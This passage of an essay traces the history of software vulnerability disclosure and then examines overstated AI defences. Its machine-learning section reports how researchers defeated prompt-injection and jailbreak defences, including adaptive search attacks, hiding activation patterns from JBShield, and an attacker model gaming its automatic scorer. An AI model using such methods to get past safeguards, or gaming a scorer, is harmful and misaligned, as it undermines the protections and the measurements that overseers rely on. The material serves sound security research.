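The Symantec figures compare secret flaws with public ones without separating the ways a flaw can become public, so a vendor's patch announcement counts as disclosure just as a Bugtraq post does. Judging full disclosure would require comparing it with other kinds of disclosure.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full and limited disclosure in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They found that after full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the risk of a first attack on any given day was higher.

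A summary of the study from a course at Temple University adds that the total volume of attacks stayed the same. Full disclosure moved the attacks to earlier in the flaw's life, so they were more intense but ended sooner. Early attacks do more harm, though, if they arrive before customers have time to install a patch, and customers who patch promptly lose the most from the change.

### Combining the estimates

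The inequality from the window of exposure relates these numbers to each other. If disclosure makes a patch 2.4 times as likely on any given day, and the daily chance stays constant over time, the average wait for a patch is 2.4 times as long under secrecy. Publication then reduces total attacks only if it multiplies daily attacks by less than 2.4.

Most of the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied were probably far above that threshold. At the top of their range, publishing a flaw that the vendor then patched in 10 days would do less harm than secrecy only if the vendor would otherwise have taken more than 2,700 years to patch it.

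This calculation makes publication look worse than it is. Many of the later attacks reached machines whose owners had already installed a patch or an updated antivirus program. The few people attackers target with a secret exploit may lose far more than the many attacked with it later. The 2.4 is also an average for the flaws in one study, and if a vendor would never repair a secret flaw, the wait is infinite.

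Even so, the estimates make the fourth proposition, that the public gains more than attackers do, look doubtful for immediate publication without a patch, but much more plausible for publication after a delay. Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) models a public body such as CERT/CC, which chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor, which decides how fast to work on a patch. The paper concludes that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that the public body does better by shortening the secrecy period enough to make the vendor work faster.

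### Rescorla's objection

Both sides in this argument assumed that finding and fixing a flaw made people safer. The security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned that assumption in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004).

When an honest researcher finds a flaw and the vendor patches it, customers who install the patch are protected from anyone who would have found the flaw later. Customers who don't install it are worse off, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. The benefit depends on how likely criminals were to find the flaw on their own, and the harm on how many customers are slow to patch. Rescorla had shown a year earlier that a large share of users were still not taking adequate precautions weeks after a flaw was announced.

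The chance that criminals find the same flaw depends mainly on how many flaws the program has. Suppose criminals find 10 flaws a year at random in one program. If the program has 20 flaws, they have a 50% chance of finding a particular one within a year, so repairing it is valuable. If it has 1,000, the chance is 1%. Repairing the flaw then protects hardly anyone, while announcing it puts everyone who patches late at risk.

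Rescorla reasoned that if honest researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should find fewer in a program as it got older. He looked at the rate of discovery in several operating systems and couldn't rule out that it stayed constant for years. He concluded there was no good evidence that disclosing flaws reduced the total cost of break-ins.

His argument counts against coordinated disclosure at least as much as full disclosure, because it applies to any announcement. His data did not reveal a decline in the supply, but that does not show there was none, because a slow decline would be hard to see in a few years of noisy counts.

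Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter looked for the decline where they were more likely to find it. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), they traced each flaw reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it. This let them separate old code from new, so that the flaws programmers keep adding with new code would not hide any improvement in the old code.

About 62% of the flaws had been there since before the study began. There was strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported these old flaws fell, but it fell slowly, and finding half of them took at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's programmers cared more than most about security and searched their own code for flaws, so the result may not hold for ordinary commercial software.

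*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), a larger study by Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues, estimated longer lifetimes. On average, a flaw in a large open-source project survived for about four years before someone fixed it. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. Vulnerable code also disappeared faster than other code, which is some evidence that searching improves software, as Ozment and Schechter thought. But flaws that last this long leave criminals plenty of time to exploit them, so the slow decline doesn't answer Rescorla's objection either.

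The rate of rediscovery, meaning how often a second person independently finds a flaw that someone else is keeping secret, would settle more of the question. LeBlanc thought rediscovery was uncommon and called the idea that everyone else would magically notice a flaw "hogwash". The 17% figure from the honeypots suggests it was not rare, though those flaws all later became public and may have been easier to find than the ones that never did. Vendors are in a much better position to measure the rate than the economists, who had no internal list of flaws to work from. By LeBlanc's account, Microsoft's staff found most of the company's known flaws themselves, so Microsoft could have counted how often an outsider later reported one already on its list.

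## Coordinated disclosure and the fixed deadline, 2002 to 2026

In the economists' model, the best period of secrecy was shorter than vendors would choose, but the model could not give the number of days. Finders and vendors had been proposing numbers since 2000.

In June of that year a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that other finders could adopt. If a vendor did not answer a report within five working days, the finder could publish. If the vendor answered, the finder would hold off as long as the two stayed in touch, however long the fix took. In October CERT/CC went further, saying it would publish 45 days after a report whether or not a patch existed. It kept the right to move the date in unusual cases, and it still did not publish exploits.

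After Culp asked finders to show restraint in his 2001 essay, Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal, formerly known as Weld Pond at the L0pht, tried to make good conduct a formal standard. In February 2002 they submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the Internet's technical standards. Members objected that the organisation dealt with how machines communicate and should not regulate how people behave, and the two soon withdrew the draft.

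Much of it reappeared in July 2003 in guidelines from the Organization for Internet Safety, a group of vendors and security companies that included Microsoft, Oracle and Wysopal's employer, @stake.

| Rule | Time to answer a report | Time to produce a fix | Details after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain Forest Puppy, 2000 | 5 working days | No limit while the vendor cooperates | No set delay |
| CERT/CC, 2000 | None stated | 45 days, then publication | No exploits |
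| Christey and Wysopal, 2002 | 7 days | 30 days, or longer if the vendor gives reasons | Finder waits up to 30 days |
| Organization for Internet Safety, 2003 | 7 days | 30 days, as a starting point for negotiation | Finder waits 30 days |

Only CERT/CC's figure was a disclosure deadline. The vendors' guidelines gave a shorter period, 30 days, but a vendor could ask for more time, and a finder who disagreed was supposed to bring in a mediator.

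### The Full-Disclosure list

On 9 July 2002 Len Rose started the Full-Disclosure mailing list, which he ran with John Cartwright. The founders and many early members thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse. Its moderators decided what appeared and when, and since 1999 it had belonged to SecurityFocus, which sold security information. Full-Disclosure was only lightly moderated, so anyone who found a flaw could publish it at once.

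Eight days later, news came that Symantec was buying SecurityFocus. The sale can't have caused the protest, but it gave the protesters more to complain about. Bugtraq's moderators stopped approving posts at weekends, and Symantec used information from some of the delayed posts in a paid alert service.

In March 2014 Cartwright closed the new list after a researcher demanded that he delete a large amount of old material and threatened legal action. Cartwright wrote that he had always expected such a demand to come from a vendor. Gordon Lyon, who wrote the network scanner Nmap, restarted the list the same month.

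### Cisco and Michael Lynn, 2005

The new rules assumed that vendors had come to accept publication once a patch was out. Cisco, whose routers carried much of the Internet's traffic, tested that assumption in July 2005. Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, planned to show at the Black Hat conference that an attacker could run code on a Cisco router. Most people had thought a flaw in the router's software would at worst crash the router.

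In April, Cisco had already repaired the flaw that Lynn used in his demonstration, but Cisco and Lynn's employer still agreed to cancel the talk, and Cisco had people cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned on 27 July and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him and the conference that day, and on the 28th he accepted a permanent order not to discuss the material. Copies of the slides were already circulating. On the 29th Cisco published an advisory acknowledging that the flaw could let an attacker run code.

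Cisco's engineers had repaired the flaw three months before the talk, so the usual complaint about slow repairs doesn't apply. But the company had not told customers how badly they needed the update. Routers are awkward to update, and an administrator who thinks a flaw can only cause a crash may reasonably delay. Because of the talk, customers got the missing information within two days, but attackers also learned that Cisco's routers were worth studying.

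### Microsoft drops "responsible"

On 5 June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the Windows help system. Five days later he published it on Full-Disclosure with working exploit code. He said he had spent those days trying to get Microsoft to commit to a fix within 60 days. Attackers began using the flaw within a week, and by the end of June Microsoft had counted attacks on more than 10,000 computers. It released a patch on 13 July, 38 days after the report.

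The episode supports both sides. Ormandy said Microsoft would not promise a patch within 60 days, yet it released one well within that time. But thousands of its customers came under attack before the patch was out. If he had waited the full 60 days, Microsoft might have patched the flaw before any criminal knew of it.

On 20 July Google's security staff argued that "responsible" had become a loaded word and that 60 days was a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Two days later Microsoft announced that it would say "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead, but it did not accept a deadline and wanted finders to hold back the details until it had a patch, unless attacks had already begun. In August the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, set a six-month deadline, which it later cut to 120 days.

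### Project Zero's ninety days

In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team to look for flaws in any widely used software, including Google's own. Ormandy was one of its first members. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then its system automatically published the report, usually with a proof of concept.

According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers adopted the deadline because of their experience with more than a decade of coordinated disclosure without one. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team also kept finding that attackers had already discovered the flaws it was reporting, so it did not think vendors could safely take their time.

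Microsoft soon missed the deadline. On 29 December 2014 Project Zero published an unpatched Windows flaw, and on 11 January 2015 it published another, two days before Microsoft's scheduled monthly update, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that the decision felt less like a principle than a "gotcha", with customers suffering as a result. His complaint was fair about those two days, since publishing the flaw could hardly speed up a patch that was already scheduled.

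In February 2015, Google began allowing vendors up to 14 more days if they set a patch release date within that period, and it stopped letting deadlines fall on weekends or holidays (*Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015).

Project Zero also changed its policy to give customers more time to install patches. For years it could publish as soon as the vendor released a patch, which left customers no time to install it. In 2020 the team switched to publishing on day 90, even if the patch came out on day 20. Willis (2020), writing for the team, expected vendors to patch faster so that their customers would have more of the 90 days left. But Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how long patches took, so the team gave customers 30 days from the patch's release.

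The table shows when the technical details would come out under each version of the rule.

| Vendor's patch arrives | 2014 | 2015 to 2019 | 2020 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | About day 20 | About day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Day 85 | About day 85 | About day 85 | Day 90 | Day 115 |
| Day 100, with the extra 14 days | No such option | Soon after day 100 | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| Day 150 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

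The last row never changed, so a vendor that misses the deadline by a wide margin still gets no extra time. Google has negotiated only over how to treat vendors that produce a fix. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

In 2021 Willis called the new rule a starting point and thought the team could probably move to 84 and 28 days the following year, but the periods were still 90 and 30 days in 2026.

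### How often vendors met the deadline

By July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule, and 95 of them had become public without a patch. The team says vendors fixed 95.5% in time, or 96.9% counting from February 2015, when the extra 14 days became available.

The second figure makes vendors look somewhat better than they were. Of the 1,927 reports since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the 14 extra days. Subtracting these reports from the total leaves 204 from before the extra days existed, of which 35 (17%) went public unpatched. Vendors therefore missed the 90-day mark about as often after the change (15%) as before it (17%), and most of the apparent improvement comes from extending the deadline. Some vendors may have used the extra days only because they were available.

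The better evidence that deadlines work comes from comparison with the decade before them. Willis wrote in 2020 that around 2014 some fixes took six months or more. Project Zero says that one vendor responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over seven years, and that another doubled how often it released security updates. Google chose these examples and did not name the vendors. There was no comparison group, and the whole industry was getting better at shipping updates over the same years.

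Project Zero also concedes that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports that came without a deadline. This is good evidence that a deadline changes a vendor's priorities, but it also means that some of the speedup came from delaying fixes for flaws that other people had reported.

Project Zero argues that publishing a handful of flaws left unpatched at the deadline hardly helps attackers, because a modern attack usually needs several flaws used together, the team normally publishes just one of them, and anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could find another. This is plausible for the hard targets Project Zero studies. It would not have been true of the Windows help system in 2010, where the published exploit was nearly ready to use.

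### Announcing that a report exists

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it, on a trial basis. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the dates, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial addresses a delay that the deadline does not cover. When a graphics chip maker fixes its driver, for example, phone companies that use the chip still have to add the fix to their own updates. With early notice, those companies know to ask for the fix.

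The notices also let customers see how many reports a vendor has open and how old they are. Under the old rule, a vendor could keep the existence of a serious report secret for three months.

On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, its running list of vulnerability reports, showed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median of 42 days from report to fix. The 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of the year's reports, and vendors had closed 40 of those (87%), three of them in the extra fortnight. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android system or Pixel phones, and two of those had been waiting since 17 March. The sixth, at Samsung, was two days late.

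These numbers are too small to show that vendors are doing worse, but they do show that the team publishes Google's failures along with other vendors'. They also show how little is known about when repairs reach users, since for 46 of the 57 closed reports the team could not say when the first user's device had received the repair.

### Whether vendors need the threat

Some advocates conclude from this history that coordinated disclosure works only while the finder can credibly threaten to publish. The best evidence for this is the decade in which Project Zero's researchers reported flaws without deadlines, and SCO's engineers had admitted much the same in 1994. Project Zero also publishes a report at once if the vendor denies that it describes a security flaw or refuses to fix it. It says that vendors have assessed its reports much more carefully since it adopted this policy.

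The threat of publication is not the only reason developers fix flaws, though. In April 2026 the volunteers behind FreeType, a program that draws fonts, fixed four of Project Zero's reports in 0, 1, 1 and 4 days, far sooner than the 90-day deadline required. LeBlanc's claim that Microsoft repaired flaws no outsider knew about also suggests that developers have other motives. The threat seems to matter most where a repair is expensive or has to compete with paying work.

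Bug bounties, in which vendors pay for reports of flaws, became common after 2010. Some programmes let finders publish once a patch is out. Others, especially those open only to invited researchers, pay on condition that the finder stays silent, sometimes even after the flaw is fixed. This condition removes most of the risk of bad publicity, so the vendor has less reason to fix the flaw.

In 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh told Zoom that any website could pull a Mac user into a video call with the camera on. Zoom offered him a bounty, but he turned it down because the terms would have kept him from publishing even after a fix. He gave the company 90 days, and when it had made only a partial repair by the deadline, he published on 8 July. Zoom first defended the hidden program that made this possible, but removed it on 9 July. Had he accepted the bounty, the program might well have stayed on people's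 machines, because Zoom considered it a convenience.

In the worst known abuse of a bounty programme, Uber used its own to pay an extortion demand. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The public found out a year later, after a change of management, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

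Nobody knows how often ordinary bounty contracts hide unrepaired flaws, for the same reason that nobody could measure private reporting in the 1990s. In the contracts' favor, a vendor that pays for reports presumably wants at least some of them, and a paid researcher has less reason to sell a flaw to criminals.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has begun to replace some of the finder's leverage with law. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A maker must send its national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15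 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The 24-hour reporting rule is stricter than any researcher's deadline, but it covers less. Vendors don't have to report a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting, and a vendor that doesn't look for attacks may not learn of them. General duties to repair flaws without delay and publish information about them after the fix begin in December 2027. Vendors send the 24-hour report to officials, not the public. In October 2023 more than fifty security specialists warned in an open letter that this would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal. The final law lets the response teams delay passing a report on, which partly answers the objection.

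### Flaws that AI finds

Every deadline so far was based on an estimate of how likely someone else was to find the same flaw. That estimate changed quickly in 2026 because many researchers began using language models to search code for flaws.

On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, wrote to a public security mailing list that he was tempted to treat every flaw found this way as easy for others to find. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) asked whether there was any point in keeping such reports secret, which his projects did for at most 90 days. He explained the next day that the flood of private reports was causing accidental early disclosures, and that public reports would let more people help. Colleagues had countered that new information took about six months to reach a public model, and that the searches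 were slow and expensive. He decided to keep avoiding secrecy where he could, but not to abandon it.

The replies included the kind of data that Rescorla's critics had lacked. Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, which shares files between Windows and other systems, said that maybe a third of its valid security bugs were being reported more than once. That is far more than LeBlanc had expected, but the rate for flaws in general is probably lower, because these finders were using similar tools on a popular program at the same time.

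The Linux kernel's developers went furthest, by treating security bugs found with AI as public. Linus Torvalds, who leads them, proposed this in May, and Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that it would help the security team a lot. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now says that a finder who used AI must treat the bug as public, because several people tend to report the same one, often on the same day. The finder should still hold back the code that triggers it and give it to the developers only if they ask. For other bugs, the team will delay a finished fix by 7 days, or exceptionally 14, and it signs no secrecy agreements.

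This is close to 8lgm's 1994 advisories, which left out the exploits, but the reasoning is different. Torvalds thought secrecy protected nothing and wrote, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, that private lists wasted everyone's time. He did not want to embarrass anyone.

Frequent rediscovery makes secrecy less useful, but AI also makes publication more dangerous. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described how quickly models can now derive an attack from a patch. Bagnall used the same point to argue for coordination, since a patch for one product can expose every other product that shares the flaw. A short period of secrecy followed by simultaneous patches seems the natural compromise, if there are enough people to make the patches.

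In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. By 22 May, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports and 629 patches. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but over that period Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for each new patch it learned of. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

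The case for a deadline rests on the vendor being able to patch faster if it cared more. That was true of SCO and probably of Microsoft, which had money and staff. Public pressure can't give a volunteer with forty valid reports more time to fix them. Publishing on day 90 then gives attackers the details without speeding up the patch, unless it attracts other volunteers, as Stanley hoped.

In June VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, noted that 10 findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and that 168 more would do so within a month. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* now gives 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with exceptions for security reasons. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on vendors only if they believe the finder will keep to it.

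The disclosure deadline had not yet started for most of the models' findings. About five months into the project, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of them had reached a maintainer. People have to check each one first, and some turn out to be wrong. The finder, rather than the vendor, now held undisclosed flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic's partners also worked under confidentiality agreements. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, the partners had asked for these agreements, and Anthropic later loosened them so that the partners could share more.

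### Bugtraq returns

Bugtraq was inactive during most of these developments. Symantec stopped approving posts in February 2020, and the consulting firm Accenture took over the list that April. In January 2021 Accenture announced that it would close Bugtraq, but reversed the decision two days later after complaints. Accenture Security's *On Second Thought* (2021) promised to keep the list running. It was the list's last message for more than five years.

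On 7 August 2026, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Jonathan Brossard announced that he had bought SecurityFocus and the Bugtraq name and was reopening the list. He described its mission as "full disclosure, researcher-first, no corporate filter", according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. Jeff Moss, DEF CON's founder, welcomed the list and left members to decide how much to publish immediately and how much to coordinate with vendors first.

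Bugtraq is no longer the only place to publish flaws, since finders can use their own websites and the Full-Disclosure list never stopped for long. Posts on Full-Disclosure suggest that such lists are still useful for publishing flaws that vendors dispute. On 18 November 2026, for example, a researcher described a flaw in a Fastly firewall product and noted in the subject line that the vendor disputed it.

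## Overstated defences in machine-learning research, 2018 to 2026

Testing an AI model's defences, like rerunning an exploit against a patched program, can reveal flaws but can't prove there are none. If a developer reports that 2% of attacks got past a safeguard, that figure covers only the attacks its testers tried, and real attackers will look for others.

A measured attack success rate is therefore a minimum. If testers count a request as blocked only when all their attacks fail on it, adding another attack can raise the rate but never lower it. The rate also depends on how they combine attacks. In an invented example, one attack fools an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) on 40 of 100 pictures, and another fools it on a different 40. A developer who reports only the best single attack will publish 40%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each picture will succeed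 on 80%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommended reporting the best attack for each picture, and pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

Many researchers test a defence on a fixed set of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. This takes little work, but the defence's designers can study those attacks beforehand and even train the defence on them. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Testing with adaptive attacks follows Kerckhoffs's advice to armies to assume that the enemy has the system.

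### Image classifiers

Researchers first learned from adversarial examples how easily a defence can be overstated. These are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels them. The usual attack works out which small changes to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, makes them, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven disrupted the signal this attack follows without removing the underlying errors, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Adaptive attacks are tailored to a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all inventors of new defences were trying them, up from about a third in 2018. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round all thirteen recent defences they chose.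 One classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the 50.0% its inventors had claimed to 0.16%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists no defence that is at once practical for large models, provably sound and robust to the relevant attacks.

### The Attacker Moves Second

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to weaker tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that language-model defences were tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. Most researchers used fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program with little computation and without adjusting it to the defence. This is partly because automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning. Skilled people often do better than these automated attacks.

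The paper's 14 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose 12 defences, most of which were first published with reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an e-mail. The defences relied on special wording in the model's instructions, training on examples of attacks, separate filters, or a check meant to be secret from the attacker.

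Nasr and colleagues tested the defences with gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. For each defence they chose the methods they thought most likely to work, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks.

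For prompt injection they mostly used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office work while an attacker tries to divert it. The table compares the success rate of the fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo with that of their automated search, which could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
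|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Anyone who tested a new defence on that model with that attack could have reported a perfect score, even if the defence did nothing.

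Some of the defences helped a little. PIGuard, a filter, limited the search's success to 71% on Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without the filter. Nasr and colleagues wrote that defences based on wording, such as Spotlighting, made models no more robust. That fits their Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so the drop may be partly luck. The researchers expected a bigger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

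MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers reported that attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attack on their own selection of scenarios, they got 5%, so the original figure was roughly right for that attack. Their search, however, succeeded in 96% of the scenarios, against 100% for Llama without the extra training. The training also raised the median number of attempts before the search first succeeded from 14 to 37. That is a real but small gain, and much less than one would expect from the reported 2%.

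MELON is a defence that runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. With Llama 3.3 70B, a search that tried attacks repeatedly and learned from the responses succeeded 76% of the time without details of the defence and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied them. An outsider could therefore achieve most of this success without inside information.

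The human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge had at least one successful attacker. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, the contestants as a group succeeded in all and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred people could attempt each scenario while the search had a single run. Among individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

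The contest also shows how much a defence's apparent strength depends on whether success is measured per submission or per scenario. In the MELON challenge, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from 11.1% without the defence. A company could truthfully advertise that MELON blocked 99.6% of attacks, even though the automated search beat it in 89% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

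Attackers can overstate their results too. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes learned to get high scores from the automatic scorer without achieving anything meaningful, so they checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### JBShield

The same thing happened with JBShield, a jailbreak defence that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) presented at USENIX Security, a leading academic security conference. JBShield examines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a request. Zhang and colleagues identified one pattern associated with harmful content and another associated with jailbreaks. If both appear, JBShield flags the request. It then strengthens the "harmful" pattern and weakens the "jailbreak" one, so that the model tends to give a safe answer.

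They tested it on five open models against nine known jailbreak methods. On average it detected jailbreaks with 95% accuracy and cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. For five of the nine methods they generated new attacks against the defended model, which is a better test than using a fixed list. They also reported 0% success for their own adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not check the 0% figure because the original paper did not describe the adaptive attack in detail and its code was not public. They designed their own attacks on the same model, assuming the attacker could see everything about the model and JBShield. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, which alone would have more or less confirmed the original claim. Because JBShield raises an alarm only when it detects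 both patterns, they then designed an attack to hide one of them. Combining the two methods gave an average success rate of 46.2% over five set-ups, and 53.4% in the strongest. In that set-up, the attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time when JBShield also adjusted the activations.

These percentages leave out requests for which the attack program produced nothing to test. Of 100 harmful requests, 88 were tested and 47 succeeded, which gives the 53.4%. An attacker would therefore have succeeded on 47% of all 100 requests, still far above 0%.

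Derya and Sunar also built a replacement. It compares activations at several points in the model with those that ordinary and openly harmful requests produce, and flags anything that resembles neither. It caught all 164 of their successful attack prompts when set to wrongly flag about 5% of other requests. They then attacked it with full knowledge of its design and succeeded 7% of the time, using 13 times as many steps.

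The 7% is open to the same doubt as JBShield's 0%. Only the inventors had tested the replacement, and only on one model. They stopped each attack after 600 steps, and most attempts ran close to that limit, so an attacker who ran more steps might do better. Athalye and colleagues had warned in 2018 against artificially limiting the attacker's computing power. The replacement was also worse than JBShield at catching some ordinary jailbreaks, detecting 58% of those from one well-known method, compared with 77% for JBShield. Derya and Sunar promised to release their code after peer review.

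### Overstatement without concealment

Most of these cases don't fit the old argument that software vendors knew about flaws and kept quiet. Zhang and colleagues published JBShield's code and data, and the developers of all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had released their code or supplied it on request. These researchers described their methods in public, where rivals could attack them, but still reported figures that were far too favourable.

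Weak testing is enough to explain these overstated claims. People who design a defence have thought of the attacks it stops, and finding one it doesn't stop can take several attempts, as it did for Derya and Sunar. Tramèr and colleagues found that many inventors had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting the attack to suit the new one. So an AI company's inflated robustness claim is, by itself, weak evidence that the company was hiding something. Unlike SCO, which had reports of its flaws and delayed acting on them, a developer that ran a weak test may have no report to hide.

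Incentives could still matter by affecting how hard people look for flaws. One of the two 2018 defences that survived was reported to have only 16% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues attributed to its inventors' use of a strong attack. Careful testing made this defence look worse than rivals that had been tested less thoroughly. Academics presumably find a near-zero attack success rate easier to publish, and a company has more at stake in the number. These papers can't settle whether such incentives explain companies' claims better than the other explanations do.

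There is some evidence that company staff will publish bad news. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which had six authors from Google DeepMind, broke 12 defences, including Google's Model Armor. This is a single case, and outsiders can't know which results companies decided not to publish.

The broken defences are also not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, though they reported every one they selected. The 2018 study is closer to a census, because it covered the nine defences at one conference that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven failed at least partly, which suggests that overstatement was common and that attackers did not find it only by picking easy targets.

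Released code made much of this checking possible. Tramèr and colleagues ran one defence's code repeatedly on the same unaltered picture and found that it gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by resubmitting a picture until it made a mistake. Another defence was supposed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples, but the team used its inventors' code to reduce this to zero. In 2018 only four of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied had complete public code. They had to rebuild others, and they released their versions so that people could check the attacks too.

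Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences and offered them code or examples. One did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Software vendors were rarely so polite to 8lgm and the L0pht, but a research defence usually has few users to endanger and no sales to lose. Nasr and colleagues gave a familiar reason for publishing their methods, that keeping quiet would be more dangerous because people would rely on defences that only appeared to work. They urged inventors to release code and make their defences easy for others to attack.

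However, outsiders could not repeat all of their work, because their reinforcement-learning attacks used a closed model without safety training, which most researchers can't get. They were limited too, since Google does not publish the code for Model Armor. They could only send it inputs and use its verdicts to improve the next attempt, which was enough to beat it but not to show which part of the design was at fault. An outsider who jailbreaks a commercial model is usually in the same position and can show that an attack works but can't identify the code responsible, so a great deal depends on how the company responds to the report.

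## Jailbreak reports and how AI companies answered them, 2023 to 2026

An AI company that receives a jailbreak report is in roughly the same position as SCO when 8lgm wrote to it, because an outsider knows how to get past its defences and may tell everyone. The company can usually get a fix to all its customers at once, as Microsoft could with Passport. But SCO's engineers had put off repairs they knew how to make, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a language model refuse every harmful request, however the attacker words it. The company may therefore only be able to block the reported attack.

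### The strings of July 2023

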